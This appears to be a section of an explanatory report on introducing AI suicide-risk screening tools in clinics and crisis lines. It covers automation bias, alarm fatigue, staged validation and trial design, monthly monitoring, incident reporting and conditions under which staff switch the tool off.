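A questionnaire takes up counselling time only when someone's answers raise concern. Parkland Health, a health system in Dallas, began screening all its patients for suicide risk in 2015, and staff identified five times as many at-risk patients within five years, according to Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026). This increase in detection does not show that fewer patients attempted suicide.

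### Trusting the tool too much, or ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms, in which a clinician follows wrong advice or fails to act because the software gave no prompt. With a suicide risk tool, the second form could be more dangerous.

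The clearest measurements come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was advice from an AI product. The advice was right for the first 10 and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

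*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also pushed accuracy below its unaided level. The paper reports that people defer more to software when its output is hard to check, and that explanations don't reliably prevent this. Voice scores are likely to have this problem because counsellors can't check a caller's jitter by ear.

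Evidence from real clinics is less alarming. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, researchers looked for signs that doctors had simply adopted a chatbot's assessments, and could not tell notes written by doctors who had its help from notes by those who did not. But the chatbot did not issue suicide warnings, so the trial is weak evidence about how a tired counsellor would react to one.

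The wording of an alert can affect how people respond to it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports an experiment in which clinicians and other participants decided whether to call the police. They followed a biased AI system when it recommended what to do, but not when it only flagged a risk of violence. A suicide risk tool should therefore never recommend police, an ambulance or admission.

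It may also help if clinicians note their own level of concern before seeing whether the software has flagged a patient. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who made their own judgement first were less easily misled. Clinicians' notes would also give the service a record of how often flags change their minds.

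Hiding low scores will not fully prevent staff from failing to ask about suicide, because they soon learn that a blank screen means the tool has not flagged the person. A service can check for this by measuring how often staff ask unflagged people about suicide before and after the tool is introduced.

Alarm fatigue is the opposite problem, in which staff see so many false alarms that they start to dismiss every alarm. The student tool's many wrong flags make this likely. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, 2025) tested how clinicians in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center respond to flags from a health-record model. When a patient's predicted chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days was at least 2%, the software randomly showed either a pop-up alert or a small icon.

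| | Pop-up | Icon |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

In the previous year, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of visits by similar patients. The icon was almost useless, and clinicians did not act on most of the pop-ups either, although neurologists had helped to design them. A crisis line that wants counsellors to notice flags will probably have to interrupt their work, so it will have to limit flags to a few per shift.

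### Stages before routine use

A service should first run the tool silently, scoring people who have agreed to it without showing the scores to them or to staff. Everyone gets the usual care, and researchers compare the scores with ordinary assessments. This shows how many flags staff would receive and whether the threshold suits local phones, accents and ages. A useful estimate of sensitivity requires about 70 students with suicidal ideation, so the university in the example would need about 1,050 participants. The consent form should make clear that nobody will act on a high score during this stage.

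*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) tested the Vanderbilt model on 77,973 patients. The model performed well overall, but its performance varied by setting, and the paper concluded that developers must recalibrate it before using it somewhere new.

In the neurology trial, the model gave the 561 patients an average predicted risk of just over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts within 30 days. The researchers found no record of any attempts or suicidal ideation. Some patients may have been treated elsewhere, but the model probably still overestimated the group's risk by a wide margin.

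The next stage is a small supervised trial in which one clinic or shift uses the flags for a few weeks and a second clinician reviews every response. The service can then see whether staff open the flags, how long they take to respond and how flagged people feel about the conversation that follows.

Only a randomised trial that measures patient outcomes can show whether a tool prevents suicide attempts. Suppose 2% of patients attempt suicide within six months under usual care, and the tool would reduce this to 1.5%. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised whole clinics. Most services would have to join with others to run a trial this large.

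Stumbo and colleagues designed a trial large enough to attempt this for a health-record model. The three health systems treat about 168,000 patients a year in their mental health clinics. All the clinics start with usual care and switch to the model in random order, a few months apart. The main outcome is the number of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts within 90 and 180 days of a visit.

This design lets every clinic use the model eventually, but other changes over the same months could affect the results, so the analysis has to adjust for time. Clinicians who ask more about suicide may also record more attempts, which could make a helpful tool look harmful. Under the protocol, enrolment was due to end in July 2025, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel described the trial as still under way in early 2026.

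There seems to be no comparable trial of a voice or image tool. New projects are still collecting data to build models. For example, Keck School of Medicine's *USC researchers to develop AI-powered platform to predict depression, suicide risk* (2026) announces a project that will record brain activity, sleep and smartphone use among students with depression.

### Monitoring, incidents and switching off

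Once the tool is in use, the service should check every month how many flags the tool raises per 100 people, how many of those flags staff open, how long flagged people wait for a conversation, and how many of them turn out to have suicidal ideation. It should also count the flags that end in a police visit or detention, and break down all these figures by sex, age, language and disability.

A sudden change in the number of flags is easy to spot. If the university records 500 students a week and expects about 127 flags, chance alone would rarely take the count below 108 or above 146. If the count jumped to 180 just after a phone update, the update would be a more likely cause than a rise in distress.

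Missed cases are harder to find. One way to find them is to invite a random sample of unflagged people to the same conversation that flagged people have. About 2.4% of the university's unflagged students would have suicidal ideation, so a sample of 200 should include about five. If counsellors found 15, the tool would be missing far more students than expected.

Staff should report near misses as well as harm. Reportable events include a flag that nobody opened, an alert about the wrong patient, and a suicide attempt or death after a recording that raised no flag. The Joint Commission requires hospitals to let staff report failures without fear of retaliation, to analyse the most serious events and to support the staff involved. After a serious event, the service should exempt the recording, the score and the software version from scheduled deletion.

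The Joint Commission also requires hospitals to decide who may change or disable their most important clinical alarms. In the same way, someone on every shift should be able to switch off the suicide risk tool without asking the vendor. The service should agree the conditions before launch, for example:

- Staff have missed the promised response time for a week.
- The number of flags has left its expected range and nobody can explain why.
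- The vendor has changed the model, or users' phones have changed, and nobody has repeated the tests.
- Sensitivity in any group has fallen below the agreed minimum.
- Someone has called the police or detained a person because of a flag alone.
- Staff have started asking unflagged people fewer questions.

A service can safely switch the tool off only if it has kept its ordinary questions and assessments. A clinic that replaced its questionnaire with the tool would have no other way to screen for suicide risk.

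### What suicide-prevention bodies and people with lived experience want

Samaritans, Mind, the youth charity PAPYRUS and the Royal College of Psychiatrists all endorse NHS England's guidance. The college's patient safety lead, Jeya Balakrishna, calls tick-box risk assessments "ineffective and outdated" in *New NHSE suicide guidance will "greatly benefit vulnerable people" says RCPsych* (2025). These endorsements concern risk prediction in general, not voice tools in particular. The International Association for Suicide Prevention has an AI taskforce whose planned work includes position statements and guidance for governments, practitioners and technology companies, according to the association's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*.

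The people with lived experience quoted by NHS England object mainly to impersonal assessment. One parent says staff asked their son three crude questions from a checklist and rated him low risk the day before he died by suicide. Another contributor writes, "We are people, not just a risk that must be managed." A voice score could feel even less personal than a checklist, because the person answers no questions.

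Another contributor found it difficult to put feelings into words, and explained that building trust took time. A developer could take this difficulty as a reason to analyse the voice, but if the tool's false alarms filled counsellors' diaries, counsellors would have less time to build trust.

Stumbo and colleagues report that patients and clinicians also fear that risk models could lead to coercive treatment. IASP wants people with lived experience to shape every part of its taskforce's work. A service could apply this principle by giving them paid, voting seats on the group that sets the threshold, reviews incidents and decides when to switch the tool off.
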